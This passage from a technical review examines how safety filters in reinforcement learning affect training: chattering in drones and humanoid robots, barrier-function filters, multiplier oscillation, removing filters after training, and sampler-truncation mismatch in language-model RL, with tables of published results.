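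The researchers tested the filters on a real Crazyflie following a wave that extended 1.5 metres to each side, twice as far as the position limit allowed. The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method that involves no reinforcement learning. It sent the drone a new target position 25 times a second. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

| Filter | Input change (m/s) | Total correction (m) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected |
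|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | – | – | – |
| One-step | 30.26 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76.0 |
| One-step, with a penalty on input changes | 15.86 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299.4 |
| M = 2 | 23.21 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81.0 |
| M = 5 | 13.69 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175.4 |
| M = 10 | 6.18 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194.2 |

The one-step filter raised the norm of the input change almost twelvefold, to 30.26. That corresponds to a typical change of 5.4 centimetres in the target position at each step, compared with 0.5 centimetres without a filter. With M = 10, the typical change fell to 1.1 centimetres, and the drone's swing near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. Because the controller was fixed, unstable learning cannot have caused the chattering.

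The smoother, multi-step filter intervened on 39% of the steps, up from 15%. It sometimes changes a safe command to avoid a larger correction later. Oh and colleagues' theorem requires a filter that leaves every safe action alone, so it does not guarantee that a policy trained behind the multi-step filter could match the best safe policy.

A penalty on input changes halved the chattering but caused even more corrections. The penalty acts everywhere, not only near a limit. When a simulated cart followed a fast but safe path, the penalised filter slowed it down, while the standard and multi-step filters did not interfere.

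The other simulations included policies trained with PPO and soft actor-critic. On the cart and pole, the multi-step filter reduced the input change by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The researchers chose starting positions from which the unfiltered controllers broke limits at least five times, so chattering may be less severe in ordinary use. Solving the planning problem took about 7% longer with M = 2 and 60% longer with M = 10.

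### Training a policy to work with its filter

A designer can also train the policy to stop pushing against the limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to PPO training, separately and together: filtering the actions, adding a correction penalty, and restarting episodes only from safe states. For a safe restart, the program draws random states until it gets one from which the filter can find a plan.

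They trained with M = 1 and tested with M = 2. Training with M = 1 has an advantage for the policy gradient, though they don't give this as a reason. With M = 1, the filter's correction depends on the current proposal and not on what the policy would do later, so Gros and colleagues' unbiased formula still applies.

The next table shows the results for the simulated figure-eight, with the filter on during every test. The unfiltered versions received a fixed penalty for each violation in training, while the filtered versions had all three changes.

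| Training | Penalty weight | Return (maximum 250) | Input change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 200.2 | 16.4 |
| Unfiltered | 0.01 | 208.3 | 10.0 |
| Unfiltered | 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| Unfiltered | 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 |
| Filtered | 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| Filtered | 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filtered | 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 |

Larger penalties made the flight smoother in both groups. Unfiltered training with a violation penalty of 0.1 produced less chattering than filtered training with a correction penalty of 1, and its return was only 3.8 lower. Results varied widely between training seeds and starting positions. The input change of 16.4, for example, had a standard deviation of 17.0.

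Filtering sped up learning when measured in steps. In the comparison of the three changes, unfiltered training needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a return of 200 as versions with filtering and safe restarts. But with all three changes, each step took about five times as long, so unfiltered training would have reached the same return in roughly half the computing time. Reducing the number of steps matters more when training happens on a real machine.

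For the real flights, the researchers trained the policies in a more detailed simulator with randomly varied dynamics and noisy observations. The drone then flew a horizontal figure-eight twice in 15 seconds with the filter on. Its commands were roll and pitch angles, each limited to ±0.25 radians. The table gives all the results as means and standard deviations. "Filtered" again means all three changes together.

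| Measure | Unfiltered, no penalty | Unfiltered, violation penalty 1 | Filtered, correction weight 0.1 | Filtered, correction weight 1 | Filtered, correction weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return in flight (maximum 375) | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 305.5 ± 0.8 |
| Input change in flight | 237.3 ± 15.9 | 143.8 ± 5.0 | 234.8 ± 13.0 | 199.9 ± 6.0 | 154.0 ± 8.7 |
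| Violations in simulated training (% of steps) | 47.7 ± 14.6 | 14.3 ± 12.8 | 11.9 ± 10.9 | 6.3 ± 7.5 | 2.7 ± 3.0 |
| Training time per step (ms) | 14.4 ± 0.1 | 14.2 ± 0.1 | 16.4 ± 0.1 | 16.4 ± 0.1 | 16.1 ± 0.1 |

The published table gives the input change in metres per second, but the commands were angles, so radians per second seems more likely. If so, a controller that switched both angles from one extreme to the other at every step would score about 342. The unfiltered policy with no penalty reached more than two thirds of that value.

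Filtered training with a weak penalty hardly reduced the chattering. At a weight of 0.1, the input change fell by 1%, from 237.3 to 234.8, much less than the variation within either group. The return rose by 19%, so the policy had learned to track the path well with the filter in place, but not to fly smoothly. The reward depends only on the drone's position, and a small penalty does little to stop the policy from pushing against a limit. A weight of 10 reduced the input change by 35%, to 154.0, but also lowered the return.

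The smoothest policy was trained without a filter and with a violation penalty of 1. Its input change was 143.8, and its return was within 1.5% of the best. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that this policy was conservative and that the flight task was simpler than the simulated one. Filtered training had a clearer advantage in safety. Violations fell from 47.7% of training steps with no penalty to 2.7% with a penalty of 10.

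Violations also fell as the penalty weight increased, although the filter stayed the same. The filter could not prevent every violation because its limits were softened and the simulator included random disturbances. A larger penalty probably helped because the policy proposed fewer actions that the filter had to correct. The flights did not include a policy trained with the filter alone, so the filter's effect on chattering cannot be separated from the effects of the penalty and the safe restarts.

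### Chattering in humanoid robots

Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, did test the filter alone. They further trained two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, which make a humanoid robot copy a reference motion, in simulated scenes where obstacles overlapped that motion. The table shows how much, in radians, the joint commands changed from one step to the next. Every version had the filter on during the test.

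| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 0.212 | 0.457 |
| With the filter | 0.259 | 0.200 |
| With the filter and penalties | 0.180 | 0.196 |
| With the filter and constraint information | 0.197 | 0.162 |
| With the filter, penalties and constraint information | 0.174 | 0.158 |

Training with the filter alone cut SONIC's command changes by more than half but increased TWIST2's by 22%. Penalties made TWIST2 much smoother but hardly affected SONIC. These results are averages over only three training seeds, but filtered training did not reliably remove chattering in the drone flights either.

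Adding constraint information to the inputs made both policies smoother without any change to the reward. This information covered how close the nearest constraint was, how fast the robot was approaching it, and which commands would move the robot away. Mohnot and colleagues explain why a penalty cannot replace it. If a ball can lie just to the left or just to the right of the hand's path, a policy that cannot detect the ball receives the same inputs in both cases, so it cannot learn to dodge in the correct direction before the filter intervenes.

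The same filter can be harmless with one policy and dangerous with another. In tests on a real Unitree G1 robot, the reference motion reached into a protected zone around a basketball. Operators had to stop five of ten trials with the version of TWIST2 trained without the filter, because the robot thrashed violently. The version trained with the filter, penalties and constraint information completed all ten trials, and its command changes were less than half as large. Operators did not have to stop either version of SONIC, and the filter-trained one had slightly larger command changes (0.551 against 0.534).

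### Filters based on barrier functions

The humanoid's filter uses control barrier functions, a common alternative to planning several steps ahead. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter makes the smallest change to the proposal that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number. If h is the distance to a wall in metres and γ is 2 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 10 centimetres the limit is 0.2 metres per second, so the robot slows down gradually. *Safety with Agency* (2025) contrasts this smooth correction with filters that override the driver of a car at the last moment. The disadvantage is that a barrier function generally protects a smaller region than Ω*.

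The theory assumes the filter can correct the command continuously, but a computer holds each command constant for a short time. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, trace the main problem to states where the command has no immediate effect on h. In those states, the condition places no limit on the command, so the filter passes whatever the policy proposes.

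A cart has position x and velocity v, and its command sets its acceleration. The safe region is where h = 1 − x² − 2v² is at least zero, so at x = −1 and v = 0 the cart is at rest on the edge. A command changes velocity before position, and a tiny change in velocity from zero has almost no effect on v², so the filter allows any acceleration. If the policy proposes −1 and the computer holds this for a tenth of a second, x becomes −1.005, v becomes −0.1 and h becomes −0.03, which puts the cart outside the safe region. Now that the cart is moving, the filter can affect h again and pushes the cart back, and the cycle can repeat.

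Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, show that such states are unavoidable for many systems. If a single smooth function defines a bounded safe region and the command acts the same way everywhere, there is at least one such state on the edge. In their simulation, a filter with one barrier function chattered and let the system leave the safe region, even though it updated the command 10,000 times a second. The chattering stopped when they used two barrier functions, chosen so that at least one always responded to the command. Using two functions also kept a real quadrotor inside its limits at 60 updates a second, whereas with one function it oscillated and crossed them.

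Faster updates do help when chattering has a different cause. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a filter in which a coefficient could jump between 0 and 1 within a single step. Shortening the step eliminated the chattering.

Noisy measurements cause another kind of chattering, because the filter reacts to errors in the measured position. According to *The Space-Time Transform* (2026), the resulting fast commands can wear out gearboxes, generate heat and make a robot's structure resonate. In its simulations, a wider safety margin prevented every violation, but the chattering remained. Smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter removed all the chattering, but only because the filter lost control of the system, which went an average of 176 metres past the limit. A low chattering score is therefore evidence of a good filter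 only if the system also stays safe.

### Instability over the course of training

Chattering and unstable learning can have the same cause. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained soft actor-critic to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to a target. Near the safety limit, the filter switched to a fallback controller that always steered the cart to the centre of the track. When the target was 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre, the critic's error rose sharply. The filter's interventions became less frequent at first, but they levelled off after about 20,000 steps and the policy learned little more.

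Cao and colleagues avoided this by blending the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × fallback action

Here λ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises smoothly to 1 at its edge. Until the state reaches the edge, a change in the proposal still affects the executed action, so the policy still gets a useful gradient. The blend also reduces exploration near the edge. At λ = 0.5, for example, the noise in the executed action has half its usual standard deviation.

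This is direct evidence that a filter can destabilise learning when its fallback works against the task, but not that unfiltered learning is generally better. Across four simulated tasks with five seeds each, the agent with the switching filter had higher returns than unfiltered soft actor-critic on three and lower returns on the cart and pole. Blending did better than switching on three tasks, most clearly on a quadrotor, where its average return was 740.8, compared with 17.5 for switching. Cao and colleagues did not measure chattering, so it is unclear how much smoother the motion became.

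### Swings of the cost multiplier

Training can also oscillate without any action filter. Methods with a cost budget, such as PPOLag, adjust the cost's weight λ, or multiplier, after each round of training (this λ is unrelated to the blending weight). The standard rule changes λ in proportion to how far the cost is over or under its budget. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows that this rule tends to overshoot.

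Suppose the budget is 25 and the cost stays constant when λ is 1. Each unit of λ above 1 lowers the cost by 10 at the next update, and each unit below 1 raises it by 10. The algorithm then adds 0.1 × (cost − 25) to λ. The last column shows the result when λ also includes a separate term, 0.05 × (cost − 25), which responds immediately to the current cost.

| Update | Cost, standard rule | λ, standard rule | Cost with the extra term |
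|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 1 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 35 | 2 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 24.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 26.6 |
| 6 | 35 | 1 | 26.1 |

With the standard rule, the cost is back within budget at update 2, but λ is still 2 because it has accumulated the earlier violations. The cost therefore keeps falling, λ drops to 0, and the policy starts to exceed the budget again. The extra term reduces λ as soon as the cost falls, so the swings get smaller.

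Stooke and colleagues found swings or slow overshoot in most of their simulated robot tasks. Changing λ faster reduced the swings, but λ then jumped between extremes and the policy earned less reward. Making λ respond immediately to the current cost damped the swings and kept the reward high over a wide range of settings. Adding a term that responds to rising cost could prevent the initial overshoot.

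These corrections need tuning, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that settings that work on one task often fail on another. Their method estimates how the cost drifts as the policy changes, compensates for the drift, and tightens the budget gradually at the start of training. It reduced the violation rate by up to 74%. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a neural network learns a separate multiplier for each state. The swings are worse there, partly because the network can lose the penalty it learned for a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting that state.

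## Adding or removing the filter after training

Chattering is one reason engineers may want to remove a filter after training. A filter also needs accurate measurements, which a walking robot's sensors may not provide, and it takes computing time. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that each correction took 16.9 milliseconds for a team of 20 simulated robots, a third of the time available for each step. Each robot's policy needed only 0.6 milliseconds. Other engineers already have a working policy and want to add a filter. Either way, the policy acts under different conditions from those in which it learned.

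### The four combinations

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone with and without a filter, then tested each policy with and without the filter. In the table, the policy trained with the filter had a correction penalty of weight 1, and the other had none.

| Training | Acting | What the combination tests | Return (maximum 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | What the agent learns from the reward alone | 222.1 |
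| No filter | Filter | Whether the policy can cope with corrections it has never experienced | 200.2 |
| Filter | Filter | Whether the agent can learn the task behind a filter | 214.1 |
| Filter | No filter | Whether the policy is safe and competent by itself | 31.2 |

The first return is the highest because the path leaves the permitted region and the unfiltered drone could follow it there. Adding the filter after training lowered this policy's return by 22 points. Training with the filter recovered about 14 of those points, so the limits themselves explain only part of the loss. Removing the filter from the policy trained with it lowered the return by 183 points. The theorem from Oh and colleagues does not cover this case, because it assumes that the same filter stays in use.

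### Why a policy keeps proposing unsafe actions

One cause is action aliasing, in which the filter turns different proposed actions into the same safe action. Without a penalty for unsafe proposals, the agent has no incentive during training to prefer safe ones. Suppose the policy proposes driving at 3 metres per second towards a wall half a metre away, and the filter has always slowed the robot to 1 metre per second. If an engineer removes the filter, the robot hits the wall in a sixth of a second.

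Gadipudi and colleagues identify a second cause. The filter keeps the agent away from near-collisions, so the training data contain almost none. Once the filter is removed, a small mistake can put the agent in a state its network was not trained on.

In one experiment, soft actor-critic was trained behind a filter, without a penalty, to steer three simulated robots past four obstacles. The robots never collided during training. With the filter off, they collided in 98.3% of episodes, although they still reached their goals. The absence of collisions during training with a filter is therefore not evidence that the policy itself is safe.

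Agents often come to depend on the filter in this way, but not always. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents and tested each with the filter on and off. The table gives success rates, averaged over ten seeds, for PPO agents whose filter switched to a backup controller when necessary.

| Task | Penalty for corrections | Filter on | Filter off |
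|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum's reward falls as it leans, which probably explains why its policies stayed away from the limit without the filter. In the docking tasks, some seeds produced agents that depended on the filter and others did not, so an engineer cannot assume that a second training run will turn out like the first. Filters that switched to a backup controller only at the last moment produced agents that did better without a filter than those trained with the smallest possible corrections. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that late intervention leaves the agent more room to explore.

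### Control barrier functions and CBF-RL

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train policies that would no longer need the filter. Their method combines an extra reward term with a control barrier function filter, which stops the barrier function h (the distance to a wall, for example) from falling faster than γh per second. If the action is a velocity v, the condition is

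∇h · v ≥ −γh

where ∇h is the direction in which h rises fastest, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. Under this condition h can approach zero but not cross it. With γ = 2 per second, a robot that starts half a metre from a wall is still at least 6.8 centimetres away after one second.

If a proposal breaks the inequality, the filter executes

v_safe = v + (−γh − ∇h · v) ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

This is a projection onto a single limit, so the computer doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem, which saves a lot of time when 4,096 simulated robots train in parallel.

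Suppose the wall is half a metre to the robot's right, so ∇h = (−1, 0), and the policy proposes moving right at 3 metres per second and forward at 1. Then ∇h · v = −3, but the inequality requires at least −1. The filter adds 2∇h to the proposed velocity, so the robot executes (1, 1).

The extra reward term is

min(∇h · v + γh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

The first part is the amount by which the proposal breaks the inequality. The rest depends on the size of the correction and never falls below −1. With σ = 0.5, the proposal (3, 1) scores −3, (1.1, 1) scores −0.14, and any safe proposal scores 0. Yang and colleagues multiplied the term by 100 in their navigation experiment, so even the small overshoot in (1.1, 1) would reduce the reward by 14. Driving straight towards the goal at full speed gave a reward of 20 per step.

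In that experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Yang and colleagues trained it with PPO and tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor reward term | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

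Training with the filter alone produced a policy that performed worse unaided than one from ordinary training. The reward term accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Adding the filter to the reward term raised unaided success by only 0.8 percentage points, or eight layouts in a thousand, which could easily be chance. With random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7% with both, 87.6% with the reward term alone). That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of layouts, but the published rates do not show how much results vary between training runs.

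The filter's benefit was clearer during training, when it prevented collisions and sped up convergence. Even the policy trained with both parts failed in 73 of the 1,000 layouts when its filter was removed, compared with 10 when it was kept.

### Humanoid robots without a filter

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the legs of a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, then ran them on the real robot with no filter. In one test, the operator's commands would have walked the robot into obstacles, but it located them with a camera and changed its speed and direction to avoid them. In another, it climbed stairs without any sensor that could detect them. The barrier function for this task was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high, but when it ran a policy trained without the filter or the reward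 term, it caught its feet and stumbled. It also climbed concrete stairs outdoors with the filter-trained policy.

These tests show that the method can work on a complicated machine, but Yang and colleagues give no failure rate for them. They also did not test the robot with a policy trained using only the reward term, so the tests cannot separate that term's effect from the filter's. *PAC-MAN* (2026) reports that, with a related method, a G1 using an onboard camera and no running filter dodged balls on 95% of throws.

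Yang and colleagues say that their policies "internalize" the safety constraints. Their evidence is how the policies behaved in these tests. Their theorem concerns a simplified robot that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. It shows that a controller that already satisfies the barrier inequality everywhere stays nearly as safe when a computer updates it in short steps, but not that a trained network satisfies the inequality. *HULK* (2026), which uses CBF-RL to train humanoids for forceful tasks, states that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee.

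The method also did poorly when several robots shared a space. Gadipudi and colleagues built a version of CBF-RL on soft actor-critic and switched the filter off after training. A single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but three robots with momentum collided in 23% to 67%. With four obstacles, few robots reached their goals even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues blame the reward term, because every route through a crowd passes close to something. They tried only three weights for the term, with one seed each, so better tuning might have helped.

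Gadipudi and colleagues make up for the missing near-collisions during training by generating states in which robots are about to collide, computing what the filter would do there, and training the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter those states. Adding this step to the soft actor-critic agent that had collided in 98.3% of episodes cut the rate to zero in 300 episodes. With 16 robots instead of the three it had trained with, the same agent collided in 13% of episodes. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew their full method on real Crazyflie drones with no filter. The drones made no contact in 17 of 18 flights, and in the other the policy steered two of them into each other.

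### Adding the filter only after training

If the filter can stay on, an engineer can keep the policy from depending on it by training without it and adding it later. Qi, Yang and Xia (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances*, compared this approach with using the filter throughout. Their simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight with three spherical obstacles near its path. In the first approach, PPO and soft actor-critic learned to follow the path without obstacles, and the researchers then added a barrier-function filter. In the second, the filter and the obstacles were present from the start of training.

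The first version was easier to train and converged more reliably. The second took longer, but it had no collisions during training and, judging by the plotted flights, stayed closer to the path. In 20 simulated tests, both avoided collisions apart from a few outliers. PPOLag, which has a cost budget and no filter, averaged two collisions, or seven under disturbances. Both filtered versions also completed the course on a real Crazyflie, even with a fan blowing at it.

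For this task, a filter added late worked about as well as one present throughout. The obstacles were small and the drone had to leave its path only briefly, so the policy needed little experience of being corrected. The figure-eight path used by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran into the safety limits, and there adding the filter late was a bigger disadvantage. Qi and colleagues never switched the filter off, so their experiment cannot show whether either policy had learned to avoid obstacles without it.

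### What the correction penalty contributes

The weight of the correction penalty made a dramatic difference to the simulated drone once Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter:

| Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 |
| 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 |
| 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 |
| 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |

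The penalty weight that gave the best return with the filter produced a nearly useless policy without it. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with or without the filter, but the spread of returns more than tripled without it, so some flights must have gone badly. Heavier penalties also reduced violations when the filter was removed, but never eliminated them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing the filter, even from a policy trained with a penalty.

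A penalty can be useful even without a filter. In experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, agents trained without a filter but penalised for violations were consistently among the best when acting without one. This may be the simpler choice for training in a simulator, where crashes are harmless.

In *Learn With Imagination*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that the size of a correction is a poor measure of danger. They instead simulate the blocked action and penalise the agent according to how much less safe the next state would have been. On the task where they compared the two penalties, theirs led to fewer violations, and their policies had almost none when tested without the filter. The method requires a simulator that can predict the results of unsafe actions.

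Sun and colleagues also prove that, in a world without randomness, a policy is safe without the filter from a given starting point if and only if the filter would never have corrected it on the way. A low average number of corrections is therefore not enough. A policy that needs a correction on one step in 1,000, independently at each step, has a 63% chance of needing at least one in a run of 1,000 steps. Nobody has proved that training with a penalty brings the number of corrections to zero.

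Gadipudi and colleagues prove a more forgiving result for robots that move at exactly the commanded velocity. If the policy never violates the barrier inequality by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/γ. Small errors do not add up, because the inequality requires a robot to retreat faster the further it is past the edge. In their experiments, γ was 3 per second and the filter kept a margin of 7.5 centimetres around obstacles, so a policy that never exceeds the permitted approach speed by more than 0.225 metres per second cannot hit one.

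An engineer still has to know how large the policy's errors will be in states it has not yet visited. Gadipudi and colleagues can bound the probability of a collision from the training error, but only if they assume that the states used for imitation cover those the policy will visit. For robots with momentum, the proof leaves little room for error. In one simulated worst case, a robot used 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre margin, so they rely on tests for these robots.

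## Reports from language-model training

Some developers who train language models with reinforcement learning filter the models' actions during training. The evidence on how this affects learning is weaker than the evidence from simulated control tasks, because it comes mostly from engineering reports and accounts of incidents, with few controlled comparisons.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each token in its vocabulary. Exploration needs no added noise because the software draws each token at random from these probabilities. The reward usually comes at the end, for example when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem.

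Part of the text a language model generates may form a tool call, which is a request to run a command or open a file. For safety, it makes more sense to treat the whole call as the action than each token, because a command can be dangerous even if every token in it is harmless. A filter can therefore prevent the model from sampling certain tokens or block tool calls before they run.

### Truncated sampling

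Truncated sampling is a widely used token filter, but developers use it for quality rather than safety. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the shortest list of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the kept tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, as an action mask does.

A vocabulary can contain 150,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. If the nonsensical ones have a combined probability of 1% at each step, an answer of 1,000 tokens will contain about ten of them. Truncation prevents this by excluding the least probable tokens from sampling. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, recommends truncation during training, partly because it avoids updating the policy on extremely improbable tokens. Truncation doesn't make a model safe, because it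 doesn't exclude a dangerous command that the model gives a high probability.

If the learning algorithm ignores the truncation, it miscalculates the ratio that PPO and related algorithms use to limit each update. This ratio is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the software sampled it. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 and the kept tokens total 0.90. The software samples this token with probability 0.30/0.90 = 0.333. If the learner uses the original 0.30 for the current policy, the ratio is 0.30/0.333 = 0.9, although the policy has not changed.

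Now suppose an update raises the token's probability to 0.33 and the total for the kept tokens to 0.91:

| Where truncation applies | Ratio before the update | Ratio after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.30/0.30 = 1 | 0.33/0.30 = 1.1 |
| Sampling only | 0.30/0.333 = 0.9 | 0.33/0.333 = 0.99 |
| Sampling and learning | 0.333/0.333 = 1 | 0.363/0.333 = 1.09 |

In the middle row, the update made the token a tenth more likely, although the token appears to have become slightly less likely.

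The errors multiply if the algorithm uses a single ratio for the whole answer. If the ratio is 0.9 at every token, the product is 0.35 after 10 tokens and 0.00003 after 100. Even if truncation removes only 1% of the probability at each token, the product after 1,000 tokens is 0.00004. The algorithm would then treat an answer from the current policy as one that policy was very unlikely to produce.

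Small errors accumulate even without truncation, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) explains that reweighting the answers could in theory correct this. But where the mismatch is worst, the weights become so small that the gradient estimate is too noisy to use.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* also uses these probabilities to discard failed answers from a policy that has since changed too much, and truncation could disrupt this. Its algorithm takes the logarithm of the ratio of the sampling probability to the current probability, averages it over the answer's tokens, and discards the failed answer if the average exceeds a threshold. In the example, truncation would give a value of ln(0.333/0.30) = 0.105 even if the policy had not changed, so the learner might discard failures that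 it could have learned from.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* addresses this problem by recording which tokens the sampler kept and applying the same mask to the current policy during learning. *Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula, which masks the logits in the same way as for game actions. Both probabilities then refer to the same list of tokens, so an unchanged policy has a ratio of 1 at each token and over the whole answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p sampling with this mask keeps the model's language consistent during training. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* use the simpler solution of turning truncation off.

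### How the mismatch changes the policy

The mismatch can harm training even when the algorithm makes only one update per batch and needs no ratio. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, traced the harm to the score in the policy gradient. The scores no longer average zero if the software samples from the masked probabilities but the learner computes the score from the original ones. Some agents in the strategy-game experiments on masking had the same mismatch.

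In the example, suppose every sampled token has an advantage of 1, so no token is better than any other and the average update should be zero. The table shows the average update to the logits, added up within each group of tokens and before multiplying by the step size:

| Tokens | Policy's probability | Sampling probability | Update, advantage 1 | Update, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token in the example | 0.30 | 0.333 | +0.033 | −0.033 |
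| Other kept tokens | 0.60 | 0.667 | +0.067 | −0.067 |
| Excluded tokens | 0.10 | 0 | −0.100 | +0.100 |

The update makes the excluded tokens even less likely when the advantage is positive and more likely when it is negative, although the model never sampled them and there is no evidence that they are any good. Multiplying each token's update by its ratio of 0.9 only shrinks the numbers in the last two columns by a tenth. Wang and colleagues proved that no weighting of the sampled tokens removes the error unless every weight is zero.

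Developers usually have the model write a group of answers to each problem and subtract the group's average reward, so the answers' advantages add up to zero. But the update applies each answer's advantage to every token in it, and wrong answers tend to be longer. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and an advantage of 0.5, and a wrong one has 300 tokens and an advantage of −0.5. The average advantage per token is (100 × 0.5 − 300 × 0.5)/400 = −0.25. The tokens excluded from sampling therefore gain probability, which increases the mismatch between the policy and the sampling distribution and makes the next update push them up further. With top-k sampling there is no limit on how much probability the excluded tokens can accumulate, so the policy can become almost random.

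Wang and colleagues observed this while training a two-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The sampler kept at most 20 candidate tokens at each step and then applied top-p at 0.95. About 30% of answers reached the length limit, and in the first version below the learner counted them as failures. The second version also adjusted the baseline so that the average advantage per token was zero. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems, averaged over two or three seeds. All versions started at about 45%.

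| Version | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated sampling, no correction | 28.1% | 0% | stopped at step 50 |
| Truncated sampling, adjusted baseline | 55.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| Truncated sampling, same truncation in the learner | 55.9% | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| No truncation, adjusted baseline | 58.4% | 65.7% | 69.7% |

The second and fourth versions differ only in the truncation, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that truncation caused the collapse. In the first version, the average entropy per token rose from 0.3 to about 5, equivalent to an even choice among more than 140 tokens. The adjusted baseline delayed the same rise by 17 or 18 steps but could not prevent it, because failed answers contained more positions where the model was unsure and truncation removed more of the probability.

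When the learner instead left over-length answers out of the update but still counted them in the average reward, entropy fell to 0.07 and accuracy ended between 61% and 69%. How the learner treated unfinished answers therefore determined whether the policy became almost random or almost deterministic. In 15-step runs without truncation, the same choice made almost no difference to entropy.

A permissive filter reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Top-p sampling at 0.99 discards at most 1% of the probability at each token, but it still produced 28% of the difference in entropy between the two treatments of over-length answers. PPO's usual safeguards didn't help. Using the correct ratio for each token left 98% of the difference, and making four clipped updates per batch instead of one increased it sevenfold.

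Wang and colleagues also continued training a nine-billion-parameter model from a point where it scored 78.7%. After ten more steps with truncated sampling and no correction, its accuracy fell to 75.3%. When the learner applied the truncation too, accuracy was 84.2%, about the same as without truncation. Some of this gain may be recovery from the previous 20 steps of training, which had used the uncorrected method. The effect varies between models. In a seven-billion-parameter model, entropy responded about an eighth as much to a mismatch of similar size.

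Many developers avoid the problem by not truncating. Wang and colleagues surveyed 105 technical reports and training recipes, of which 55 disclosed how they sampled during training. Of these, 46 had no truncation or other mismatch, two truncated and corrected for it, and seven had an uncorrected mismatch. The survey provides little evidence about the largest models, because most reports on them don't disclose the sampler.

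Applying the same mask in the learner removes the error, but the excluded tokens get no direct update at that point in the text. The policy is therefore trained for use with truncation. Wang and colleagues tested the nine-billion-parameter model with truncation on, so those accuracy figures don't measure its performance without truncation.

### Refused and penalised tool calls

When software refuses a tool call, it can return an error message, which the model reads next. This makes the filter part of the environment, and the record pairs the call the model proposed with its actual result, as an unbiased policy gradient requires.

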